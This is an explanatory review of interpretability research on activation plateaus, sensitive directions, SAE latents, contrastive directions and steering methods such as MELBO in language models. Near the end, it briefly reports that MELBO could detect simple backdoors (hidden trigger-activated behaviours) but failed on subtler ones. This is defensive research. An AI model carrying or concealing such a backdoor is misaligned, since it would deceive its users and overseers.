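Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies beyond the plateau. They took pairs of prompts, recorded each prompt's activation after the first layer (A and B), and ran the model from 50 points on the line between them. The measure was

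d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F stands for the remaining layers and α runs from 0 to 1. One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", after "a cloud of", the curve was nearly straight, and they concluded that both activations lie in one region. This is a weaker inference. They divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line could also mean that there is no plateau between the two prompts.

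They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, on five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. The curves were almost straight in models with random weights, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

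A stable region must contain a great many polytopes, which are regions where no neuron switches on or off. A ReLU network is exactly linear inside each polytope, but this can't by itself explain a plateau that spans many of them. On lines that seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions, Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of neuron gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had changed sign by the end of the line.

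### Where the plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced plateaus to particular parts of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They moved the last token's activation from one prompt's value to another's, as Janiak and colleagues had done, but along an arc instead of a straight line so that its length didn't dip in the middle. If x is the output at some step and A and B now stand for the two prompts' normal outputs, their measure was

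‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

which goes from 0 to 1. The curve became flatter at both ends and steeper in between with each successive layer. What mattered most was the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which contains the neurons. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind of block at a time by replacing its output with its average over all the steps. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Attention therefore wasn't responsible for these plateaus, although it could in principle produce them, since it converts its scores into weights that level off near 0 and 1. A version of GPT-2 Large without the rescaling before each block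 had almost identical plateaus. But that version started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so it may have kept behavior it learned with rescaling.

They then measured how much each MLP's output changes when its input changes slightly. This sensitivity spiked at the boundary between the two prompts and was low elsewhere. The effects roughly multiplied from layer to layer, so a modest difference in sensitivity at each layer is enough to produce a sharp step. For example, if each layer stretched small differences by 10 per cent at the boundary and shrank them by 5 per cent on the plateau, then after 30 layers a difference at the boundary would have grown to about 17 times its original size, while one on the plateau would have shrunk to about a fifth.

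These results fit the theory of computation in superposition, in which neurons perform error correction, but they would fit nearly any other explanation, because MLPs supply most of a transformer's nonlinear steps. The detailed results also come from a few example pairs in one old model.

Other researchers have followed perturbations through the layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations moved to unusual positions at layer 7, 15 or 23 tended to return towards their normal path, but those moved at layer 31, the second-to-last, often ended up far away. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the component of the activation along an injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. The injected directions were steering vectors, which are supposed to carry meaning, so meaningful perturbations fade along their original direction too. This is compatible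 with error correction, since later layers may read a feature and write its consequences along other directions. Whether a perturbation survives along its own direction is therefore a poor test of whether the model used it.

### A first test of sensitive directions

To avoid relying on SAEs when testing whether features end the plateau sooner, Heimersheim and Mendel used "poor man's" features, which point from the starting activation towards the activation of an unrelated snippet. If about 100 features are active on each snippet, moving in such a direction changes a couple of hundred features and leaves thousands unchanged, whereas moving in a random direction changes all of them slightly.

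The comparison directions pointed towards artificial activations of the kind described above, and the plateau was longer in those directions than towards real activations. For each curve, Heimersheim and Mendel measured the perturbation size at which the KL divergence exceeded 0.5. This separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though not cleanly. Heimersheim later reported that the difference disappeared when he perturbed the last layer instead of the second. The effect therefore depends on the intervening layers, and the conversion of activations into predictions can't explain it alone.

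They had also tried isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, but rejected them as a baseline because GPT-2 was much less sensitive to them. Real activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. Suppose 20 of the 768 dimensions account for 80 per cent of the variance. An isotropic direction has on average 2.6 per cent of its squared length in those 20 dimensions, whereas a direction with the covariance of real activations has 80 per cent. If the later layers react mostly to those dimensions, then for perturbations of equal length, the second is in effect more than five times as long as the first. GPT-2 will be more sensitive to almost any direction computed from real activations than to an isotropic one, whether or not that direction is a feature.

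### Gurnee's anomaly and a better baseline

An isotropic baseline had already produced one puzzling result. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction of it and compared the damage with that of a random replacement at the same distance ε from the original:

‖x_random − x‖ = ‖SAE(x) − x‖ = ε

Over about 2 million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the SAE's reconstruction as for the random error, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. SAE errors might reinforce each other from token to token while random errors cancel, so he also changed the activation at just one token in each passage. The KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as large for the SAE's error. For SAEs trained on the attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The results suggested that SAEs systematically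 lose something the model's predictions depend on, and that reducing reconstruction error might not fix this.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that the baseline explained most of this. They also found a flaw in the earlier test of sensitive directions. Moving from an activation x towards another activation a gives

x + t(a − x) = (1 − t)x + ta

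so at t = 0.5 every feature of the original text has half its normal strength. Removing features is known to be disruptive. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had found that deleting an active SAE latent affects the output far more than doubling it. A direction that contains −x therefore has an unfair advantage over one that doesn't, such as the direction of an SAE latent. Lee and Heimersheim's solution was to take the difference between two other activations, which adds something to x and leaves the original intact. They compared five kinds of direction.

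| Direction | Calculation | Removes the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, with equal probability | No |
| Towards an artificial activation | r − x | Yes |
| Artificial mixture | r₁ − r₂ | No |
| Towards a real activation | a − x | Yes |
| Real mixture | a₁ − a₂ | No |

Here r is an artificial activation with the right mean and covariance. They perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token, using perturbations of length up to 101. Two activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart. On average, directions that removed the original activation changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did. In the versions with −x, real activations still had a larger effect than artificial ones, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found, but the two mixtures had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim has since noted in the original report that he is less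 confident in its sensitive-direction result.

The correction has limits. Both directions in the original comparison contained −x, so its presence alone can't explain why one had more effect. In a post on the same experiments, Lee also reports that removing the original activation made very little difference when perturbing layer 2 and measuring L2 distance. The original experiment also perturbed an early layer, although its main measure was KL divergence.

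Gurnee's anomaly, the abnormally large effect of SAE errors on the output, mostly disappeared when the baseline was artificial mixtures. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as a mixture of the same size, while at other layers they did somewhat more or less. The errors are still partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of an SAE's error vector from the original activation.

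Individual SAE latents also looked less special against the better baseline. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along the directions of latents that were inactive in the passage. Every SAE they tested beat isotropic directions, but only some beat the artificial mixture. SAEs that use fewer latents at a time had more influential directions. Their latents might be closer to true features, or might only line up better with the directions along which activations vary most.

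Lee and Heimersheim had expected a larger effect from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, either alone or along with its activations. At a similar sparsity, latents from SAEs trained only on predictions had the least effect of the three types tested. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these latents are spread more evenly across all directions, including many that the model barely uses. All these comparisons use averages, and the differences were less clear in individual curves.

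An isotropic baseline can also err in the opposite direction. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) tests whether pushing along selected SAE latents stops a model from revealing personal information. Isotropic pushes may move activations so far from their usual range that they disrupt predictions more than the selected latent does. A second control addresses this by pushing the same amount along 20 other latents from the same dictionary. If the selected latent does no better than those, its description tells us nothing more about the effect.

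### Building activations from SAE latents

If real activations are sums of SAE latents, a researcher should be able to assemble new ones that the model processes like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small by perturbing the last token's activation after the first layer. For the simplest version, which they call a "bag of SAE latents", they took the strengths of the latents active on a real snippet and assigned them to randomly chosen latents. A second version required each replacement to be about as rare as the latent it replaced. A third, structured version also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

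They then pushed real activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the L2 distance at the last layer rose most steeply.

| Target | Mean length of push at the steepest point | Mean share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Structured | 21.7 | 56% |
| Matched for rarity | 24.9 | 57% |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 55% |
| Artificial activation | 26.2 | 65% |

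By length, the structured targets are clearly the closest to real ones, which led Giglemiani and colleagues to conclude that real activations are more than a bag of latents. The last column supports that conclusion much less, because targets made from random latents do about as well there as structured ones. The structured targets also lie closer to the starting point than those matched only for rarity, and the jump comes earlier when the target is nearer.

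The 52 per cent for real targets suggests another explanation for the sensitive-direction results. If two real activations lie in stable regions of similar size, the boundary between them should be about halfway. A push towards a real activation may end the plateau early because it enters another prompt's region, without any feature crossing a threshold. An artificial activation has no such region around it, so the jump comes later. This might also explain why the advantage of real activations nearly vanished in Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures, which don't point towards any particular real activation.

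Giglemiani and colleagues also tested whether the assembled activations have plateaus. They started from each kind of activation, pushed in a random direction, and noted when the L2 distance passed 20. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus around the structured activations were no flatter than those around artificial ones, and the plateaus around the activations matched for rarity were the least flat. A separate check indicated that the SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to the gap. So SAE latents, at least when combined in these ways, leave out something that makes GPT-2 robust around real activations.

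### Contrastive directions

Until 2026 these experiments lacked a good example of a feature to test. That March, researchers used contrastive directions as examples in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They computed directions for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female, each from 30 matched prompts per side. They then took ten new prompts from one side, rotated their activations towards the other side at constant length, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. They perturbed activations at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen. The random baseline was the difference between two activations from unrelated web text, the same idea as Lee and Heimersheim's real mixture.

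In all three models, contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones. SAE latents mostly behaved like random directions, whether they were the most active on the prompt, the most active on the opposite side, or taken from anywhere in the dictionary. The results held when the researchers added the direction instead of rotating, measured KL divergence or cosine distance, or perturbed Gemma at layer 8. The angles also matched visible changes in behaviour. In Qwen, rotating about 20 degrees from English towards Mandarin turned around 80 per cent of the output tokens into Mandarin, the highest share at any angle.

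This was the first clear case in which GPT-2's successors responded very differently to candidate features than to a realistic random baseline. The researchers were premature in taking the SAE result as evidence that SAEs don't find the model's true features, because a later experiment that compared directions with their own mixtures found that the most active SAE latents were special.

The results for contrastive directions also call for caution, because each contrastive direction averaged 30 differences while the random baseline used single differences. If each matched pair differs by 1 along the concept's direction and by 2 in various unrelated ways, the difference for one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with that direction. Averaging 30 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.37 and raises the similarity to 0.94. Contrastive directions are therefore much more concentrated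 than the baseline. The random-difference directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a few months later are a fairer control because they are also averages.

The starting point also matters, because rotating an English prompt's activation from English towards Mandarin weakens whatever marks it as English as well as adding Mandarin. This is a milder form of the problem Lee and Heimersheim identified, since it also removes something the model was using. The later experiments partly avoid it by starting from generic web text. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that directions for wealth and gender produced a larger response than random ones at every angle. The difference was statistically clear but did not hold for every snippet; at each angle, it held for at least 63 per cent of them. The comparison used isotropic random directions, which are the easiest baseline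 to beat.

### Explanations without error correction

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't show that error correction causes the results. In a comment on the 2024 report, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that correct behaviour and linear features would be enough to explain them. For example, when a multiple-choice question follows a few worked examples, changing the examples slightly changes the activations but not the right answer, so a model that answers correctly must tolerate small differences. It doesn't need to behave well around activations that text never produces. Linear features would explain the sensitive directions, because the model reads information along particular directions and a random push hardly moves an activation along any of them.

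All of this can happen without superposition. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions but reads only ten perpendicular features, so it has ample room and no interference to correct. A random push of length 1 has a component of about √(10/768), or 0.11, in the space of those ten features, so a push of the same length along a feature has roughly nine times the effect. If the activations vary only in those ten dimensions, a baseline that matches the covariance of real activations would remove this contrast, which is another reason to require such a baseline.

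Heimersheim agreed that the results couldn't distinguish superposition from its absence. He had assumed superposition and was looking for error correction. But he didn't think correct behaviour counted as an explanation, because it leaves open how the model shrinks a perturbation as it propagates. He acknowledged that many mechanisms could do this, including any that require a signal to pass a ReLU's threshold.

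Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two further possibilities. One is that models learn a general robustness, with broad basins around familiar activations, whether or not they also correct errors. A model can give robust answers without erasing the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed the activations of one of two sentences and asked models an easy question about the sentences. All the models answered perfectly until the disturbance passed some threshold. Over part of the range below that threshold, the models could also tell which sentence had been disturbed, so some trace of the noise must have reached the later layers even though it didn't affect the answer to the easy question.

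The other possibility is that natural activations lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, a data manifold, and that later layers return activations to it when they stray. A random push moves an activation off the surface, and later layers undo it. A push from English towards Mandarin moves the activation to another part of the surface, so its effect can persist even if there is no fixed direction for Mandarin. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) supports a version of this view. It reports that natural activations sit in separate basins and that successive layers pull nearby points back into them. It also reports that the space between pairs of natural activations has a two-lobed shape, which is absent for shuffled activations. On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another.

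These explanations make different predictions. If later layers return activations to a manifold, they should undo a pair of features that never occur together in text more readily than an equally strong pair that often does. Under the theory's error correction, both pairs should survive, because the correction depends only on how strong each feature is. Varying the starting prompt provides another test. Activating a linear feature should take roughly the same perturbation from any prompt on which it is inactive, whereas on a curved surface the useful direction changes with the starting point, as it does around the circle of weekdays.

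Evidence against Chan's explanation would have to come from counting sensitive directions. Without superposition, GPT-2 small has room for at most 768 independent features. If many more than 768 directions each ended the plateau sooner than a fair baseline, and they weren't close copies or mixtures of one another, the model would have to be using superposition. Nobody has tested nearly that many directions; the 2026 experiments used at most 33 contrastive ones.

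A more practical test extends the comparison between two directions and their mixture to larger groups. If each feature has its own sharp threshold, a push divided equally among k perpendicular features must be √k times as long as a push along one feature to end the plateau, or four times as long for 16 features. If the later layers respond only to the push's total length, the length needed doesn't depend on the number of features.

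## Does the model prefer single directions to their mixtures?

In June 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared hundreds of pairs of directions with their mixtures. If features had perfectly sharp thresholds, ending the plateau with an even mixture of two would take a push 41 per cent longer than with either alone. Mixtures of contrastive directions typically took a push about 5 per cent longer, and mixtures of control directions less than 1 per cent longer. The effect is small, but it is good evidence that the later layers treat some directions specially, and much weaker evidence that those directions are the model's own features.

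### From two directions to an exponent

The procedure starts with two candidate directions, d₁ and d₂, which the researchers first make perpendicular to the activation and to each other. A mixing angle φ then sets the proportions of a blend:

d(φ) = cos(φ) · d₁ + sin(φ) · d₂

The blend d(φ) is pure d₁ at φ = 0°, an even mixture at 45°, and pure d₂ at 90°. For each blend, they rotate the activation towards d(φ) and record the plateau-breaking angle, at which the median response passes a threshold.

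They set the threshold separately for each pair, at half the peak response of the less responsive direction, so that both pure directions always reach it. They first tried one threshold for all pairs, but some directions never reached it and others passed it almost at once, because the most responsive directions produced up to about 70 times the KL divergence of the least responsive ones. Half the peak response is partway up the slope, so the plateau-breaking angle is larger than the angle at which the flat stretch ends.

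To summarise the angles in one number, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response to a push v has the form

R(v) = F( Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p )

Each fᵢ is a direction that the later layers respond to, and wᵢ is its sensitivity. F converts the sum into a response. The exponent p determines how much larger the sum is for a push along one direction than for a push of the same size spread over several. For example, an even mixture of two directions has a component of 0.71 along each. If both weights are 1, a push along one direction gives a sum of 1 for any p. The mixture also gives 1 at p = 2, but only 0.5 at p = 4.

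The researchers never need to know F, because they compare pushes that produce the same response. If the two pure directions have plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂, the angle α for a blend satisfies

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2 and bulges outwards as p grows, approaching a rectangle. The researchers fit p to the measured angles, typically using about 33 points per pair. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ puts both directions on the same scale, so p doesn't depend on how sensitive the model is to either one.

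For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation reduces to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

The table shows what this means for two directions that each break the plateau at 20 degrees.

| p | Extra push for an even mixture | Plateau-breaking angle of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20.0° |
| 2.3 | 5% | 21.0° |
| 3 | 12% | 22.6° |
| 4 | 19% | 24.0° |
| No upper limit | 41% | 28.9° |

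In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for wealth and gender gave p = 2.40. The fitted curve differed from the measured points by 1.2 per cent on average. An ellipse would differ from a perfect superellipse with this exponent by about 3 per cent, so the two shapes are only narrowly distinguishable. The difference between the shapes is smaller for a typical pair, and the evidence that p is above 2 depends on averaging over many pairs.

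Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also checked that mixtures of these directions have a sensible meaning. They steered Gemma as it continued the opening "The other day I met someone who". Steering towards poverty produced text about a man with no money for food, steering towards female produced text about a woman's earrings, and steering towards both produced text about a homeless woman. They note that interpretable steering doesn't establish that either direction is a feature of the model.

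### Why an exponent of 2 cannot single out features

When p is 2, the sum inside F can be rewritten as

Σ wᵢ (fᵢ · v)² = vᵀAv

where A is a square matrix with as many rows as the residual stream has dimensions. However many features go into A, it has at most that many perpendicular axes with a sensitivity of their own, and those axes determine the response in every direction. A model with a million features in 4,096 dimensions could not favour all million of them.

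If three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and each has a weight of 1, the sum is 1.5 for a push of length 1 in any direction in that plane, so no perturbation test could find where the three features point.

For error correction to favour more features than there are dimensions, the exponent must therefore be above 2, but that may not be enough. With the same three features and p = 3, a push along a feature gives a sum of 1.25, while a push at right angles to one of them gives 1.30. A push along a feature gives the larger sum only when p is above 4.

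A space with more dimensions can hold more features before they become hard to tell from noise, but there is still a limit. The following estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes a million features with random directions and equal weights in 4,096 dimensions. A push of length 1 along one feature contributes 1 to the sum, but it also overlaps with every other feature, typically by 1/64. At p = 2.3, each overlap adds about 0.00008 on average, so a million of them add about 80. A push in a random direction gives nearly the same total, so the later layers would respond almost identically to both.

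This background equals the feature's own contribution at about 13,000 features when p is 2.3, 160,000 when p is 3, and 5.6 million when p is 4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's fit ignores the background on the grounds that nearly perpendicular features overlap very little. If the model has a million equally weighted features, ignoring the background makes the fitted p too low, and a true exponent of about 3.4 would produce a measured value of 2.3. Otherwise, the model must have far fewer features that matter this much. The measurement alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

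Unequal sensitivities cause another problem, even without superposition. At p = 2, an even mixture of two highly sensitive features always has more effect than a less sensitive feature. At p = 2.3 it still does, unless the less sensitive feature needs at most 5 per cent more push than the other two. No realistic exponent makes every feature more influential than every mixture, so it makes sense to compare each mixture only with its two component directions.

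### Candidates and controls

The main comparison uses layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The last column converts each mean p into the extra push for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p | Extra push at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
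| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is the strongest. It comes from 33 directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, sentiment and honesty, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. Each direction appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole directions to calculate the intervals. The interval for contrastive directions is far above the one for random-difference directions, the fairest control.

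The evidence for MELBO directions is weak. Their interval only just excludes 2, and it overlaps the interval for random-difference directions.

Random-difference directions probably give a p so close to 2 because they are already mixtures of features. If activations are sums of features, so is the difference between two activations, as Lee and Heimersheim pointed out when they proposed such baselines. Each random-difference direction draws on 60 snippets, so any two probably share many common features. A mixture of the two is then another direction of the same kind, and there is no reason to expect the model to respond to it less than to either one alone.

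A harder control, modelled on the coloured shapes, would add the wealth and tense directions together, add the gender and sentiment directions together, and measure p for the two sums. A high value would confirm that p can't distinguish a single unit from a combination of several.

Next, the researchers took 40 pairs of contrastive directions, rotated each direction step by step towards a random perpendicular one, and fitted p again at every step. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0, so the preference depends on the contrastive directions themselves and isn't produced by the fitting procedure. But the test doesn't show that p is highest at the contrastive directions, because the researchers only rotated them towards random ones, and a different rotation might have raised p.

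The contrastive result also holds up well under changes to the set-up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim:

- perturbed layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of layer 2
- measured the response at earlier layers, or with KL divergence or cosine distance
- halved and doubled the threshold
- added the direction instead of rotating towards it
- perturbed a token other than the last
- started from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code
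- repeated the test in five models from other families: Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. This rules out many accidental explanations, such as a quirk of one model or distance measure. However, the published checks cover only contrastive directions and lack matching controls in the other five models. All six models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results for SAE latents, MELBO directions and controls come from layer 2, where a model has had few layers in which to compute abstract features.

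The result is also limited to pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two directions perpendicular distorts them if they overlap. This cutoff removed 210 of the 528 possible contrastive pairs, including pairs of natural languages, whose directions all start from the same English prompts.

Those missing pairs might behave differently. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026) maps how strongly four middle layers of a Llama model stretch the space around English, Chinese and Greek activations. Each language's activations lie in their own basin, and the boundaries between the basins form a T, with English on one side of the bar and Chinese and Greek on the other. If the bar is straight and marks the end of the plateau for English text, a mixture of the Chinese and Greek directions would reach it with a shorter push than either direction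 alone, which corresponds to a p of about 1. Nobody has measured p for these pairs, but if the map is a good guide, language directions need not act as separate features with separate thresholds.

### A network with known features

In a language model, nobody can check whether a direction with a high p is a true feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore tried their method on a small network whose features are known. They took the design from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026), which studies a denoising task. The input is a long list of numbers in which two are 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise added to all of them. The network has to return the list without the noise.

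The version in the perturbation study has 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so the neurons have to share the work. It computes

y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · E x)

where x is the noisy input and E is a matrix that connects features to neurons. Each entry of E is −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random, with most entries 0. The function tanh³ suppresses small inputs and levels off for large ones. For example, it turns 0.2 into 0.008 and 2 into 0.90. This is what lets the network remove noise while keeping real signals.

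The researchers left E random and adjusted only the two scales, c_in and c_out. They counted errors on the two active features 500 to 2,000 times as heavily as errors on the others, because otherwise the network could do well by returning zero for every feature. The random matrix is a reasonable stand-in for a trained one, because when Vaintrob trained networks of this kind, with about three times as many features as neurons, the weights clustered around zero and around two values of equal size and opposite sign.

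The researchers started from a noise-free input with two active features and pushed along pairs of inactive ones. In the network with 8,192 features, a push along one feature crossed the threshold at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, a push along an even mixture of two features at 4.70, and a push along a typical random direction at 5.93. The median p over 80 pairs was between 3 and 3.4 for the three network sizes and was highest in the most crowded network.

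They then rotated the directions away from the true features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, and for random directions it was 2. So a moderately inaccurate candidate can have a much lower p than the feature it approximates. Contrastive directions are surely imperfect, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that their p of 2.3 is probably a lower bound on the value for a language model's true features.

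This argument is plausible, but the small network supports it less than the matching numbers suggest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values, because the network has only two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function. In addition, an active feature in this network normally has a strength of 1, but the pushes crossed the threshold only above 4. The exponent therefore applies to inputs far stronger than any the network normally receives, not to the rounding of values between 0 and 1 that the theory of error correction describes.

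The researchers also perturbed the small network at its input, where every feature has its own perpendicular axis. Its features overlap only among the neurons inside the network. In a language model, features overlap in the residual stream, where the perturbations are applied. The small-network experiment confirms that the method can detect error correction, but it doesn't test whether the method can separate features that overlap in the perturbed space.

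### SAE latents: low sensitivity, high exponent

The mean of 2.28 for SAE latents seems to conflict with *Finding features in transformers* (March 2026), where SAE latents ended the plateau at about the same angle as random directions.

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The March study measured sensitivity, meaning how far the researchers had to push along a direction to get a response. The exponent p measures the preference for single directions over their mixtures, and its calculation first divides out each direction's sensitivity. Suppose two SAE latents each break the plateau at 40 degrees, and their even mixture breaks it at 42. Two contrastive directions might each break it at 20 degrees, and their even mixture at 21. The model is about half as sensitive to the latents, but it prefers the single directions to their mixture in both cases.

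MELBO searches for perturbations with the largest effect on later layers, yet the directions it finds have the lowest mean p of the three kinds of candidate.

The two studies also used different latents. In March, the researchers mainly perturbed along the latents most active on each prompt. In the later study, they used the 33 most active over 10,000 snippets of web text. These 33 are 0.2 per cent of the dictionary and probably not typical of it, since latents that are very active across all kinds of text may represent something unusually basic. Lee and Heimersheim had found that GPT-2's sensitivity to SAE latents depends on how many latents the SAE uses at a time, and p may depend on this too. The result therefore shows that an SAE can find directions the model prefers to their mixtures, but not how many of the other latents share this property.

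A good candidate for a true feature should do well on both sensitivity and p, as contrastive directions do, because either measure alone can mislead. A direction could be very sensitive because it blends several influential features, in which case we would not expect the model to prefer it to similar blends. A pair of directions could have a high p even though the model barely responds to either one at any realistic strength.

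### Searching for a high exponent

Measuring p takes only a few generic snippets and no labelled data, so one could search for the directions that maximise it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They have not published these experiments, so it isn't clear how the directions failed.

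The formula suggests some possible reasons. A search for high p can return any two directions with separate, sharp thresholds, whatever causes them. For instance, the mechanism that switches on massive activations might produce such thresholds, even though it need not represent anything in the text. And because the calculation divides out sensitivity, the search doesn't penalize directions that affect the model only under very large perturbations.

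The failed search also weakens the claim that 2.3 is a lower bound. In the small network, p rose as directions came closer to the true features. If p depended only on this closeness in language models, it would be highest at the features, and the search would have found them. The search found something else, so a higher p doesn't always mean a closer match to a feature.

Even the claim that p must exceed 2 depends on what features are like, because directions inside a truly two-dimensional feature can give exactly 2. The J-lens method assigns a direction to each vocabulary token and appears to work well in other respects, but Ferreira da Silva later tested these directions and found no sign of a preference for them.

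The denoising network would allow a cleaner test of the search because its features are known, so a researcher could check whether the directions with the highest p are those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose this experiment but have not reported a result.

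## Searching for directions by their effect, and how many answers there are

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent, but the ones they found did not otherwise behave like features. Searching for a large effect has worked better, at least for changing what a model does. It has found single directions that make a small model reason step by step or answer in computer code. But these directions are far from unique, since one model has more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions that make it write code. This is close to Daniel's July 2026 prediction of a useful signal that does not map one-to-one onto the model's features.

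### Searching for the largest change

MELBO is short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed it as a way to find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for. In its simplest form, the method adds the same vector to an early layer at every token of a prompt, and adjusts the vector by gradient ascent to maximise

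‖Δ(Rv)‖², with ‖v‖ = 1

Here v is the direction, R is a fixed length, and Δ(Rv) is the change that the push causes in the activations of a later layer. The search can work from a single prompt. It stops at a local maximum, so different random starting points can give different vectors. To get more variety, the researcher can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

The fixed length matters because otherwise a longer vector could always produce a larger change. For most of their examples, Mack and Turner found an intermediate length at which the text stayed fluent but its content changed. They had worried that short vectors would do nothing and long ones would produce gibberish. At this intermediate length, random vectors usually just reworded the model's normal answer or left it unchanged. They concluded that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length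 must lie partly along a direction that later layers use.

One vector, learned from a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B-Base write out its reasoning and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 per cent. Two of the 32 vectors learned from one prompt in Qwen-14B-Chat made the model treat ambiguous questions, such as "How do I mine for diamonds?", as questions about a fantasy game. Most of the others only reworded the normal answer. Mack and Turner also tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They could detect simple backdoors using a prompt without the trigger, but the method failed on subtler ones.

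The arithmetic result is good evidence that the vector switches on an ability the model already has, since one prompt could hardly have taught it arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence that the model itself uses this vector to represent step-by-step reasoning.

Ranking candidate directions by how strongly they steer a model can give a different order from ranking them by exponent. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reports that MELBO and Power Steering, a related method that needs less compute, changed behaviour more strongly than contrastive directions, and that the changes carried over better to other tests. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's tests, however, contrastive directions had the higher exponents. The two comparisons used different set-ups, so they don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason not to choose between candidate features by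 steering strength alone.

### Using the destination of a push

MELBO's objective uses only the size of the change in the later layer. Mack and Turner's successor method, deep causal transcoding, also uses its direction. It approximates a stretch of about ten layers by a network with a single hidden layer:

Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the early layer, and uᵢ is the direction in the later layer that a push along vᵢ produces. Both have length 1. The number αᵢ sets the strength of the pair, and σ is a fixed function that the researcher chooses. The method fits vᵢ, uᵢ and αᵢ to the derivatives (slopes, curvatures and so on) of the real layers at a push of zero.

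The choice of σ determines which derivatives the method can use, and so affects whether the answer is unique. If σ is linear, the method uses only slopes, and many sets of directions fit equally well. Suppose the layers copy a two-dimensional push, so that (x, y) goes to (x, y). The features could be the two axes or two perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to them, with the same result. A standard matrix decomposition can pick out the true directions only if they are exactly perpendicular and differ in strength. It therefore can't recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

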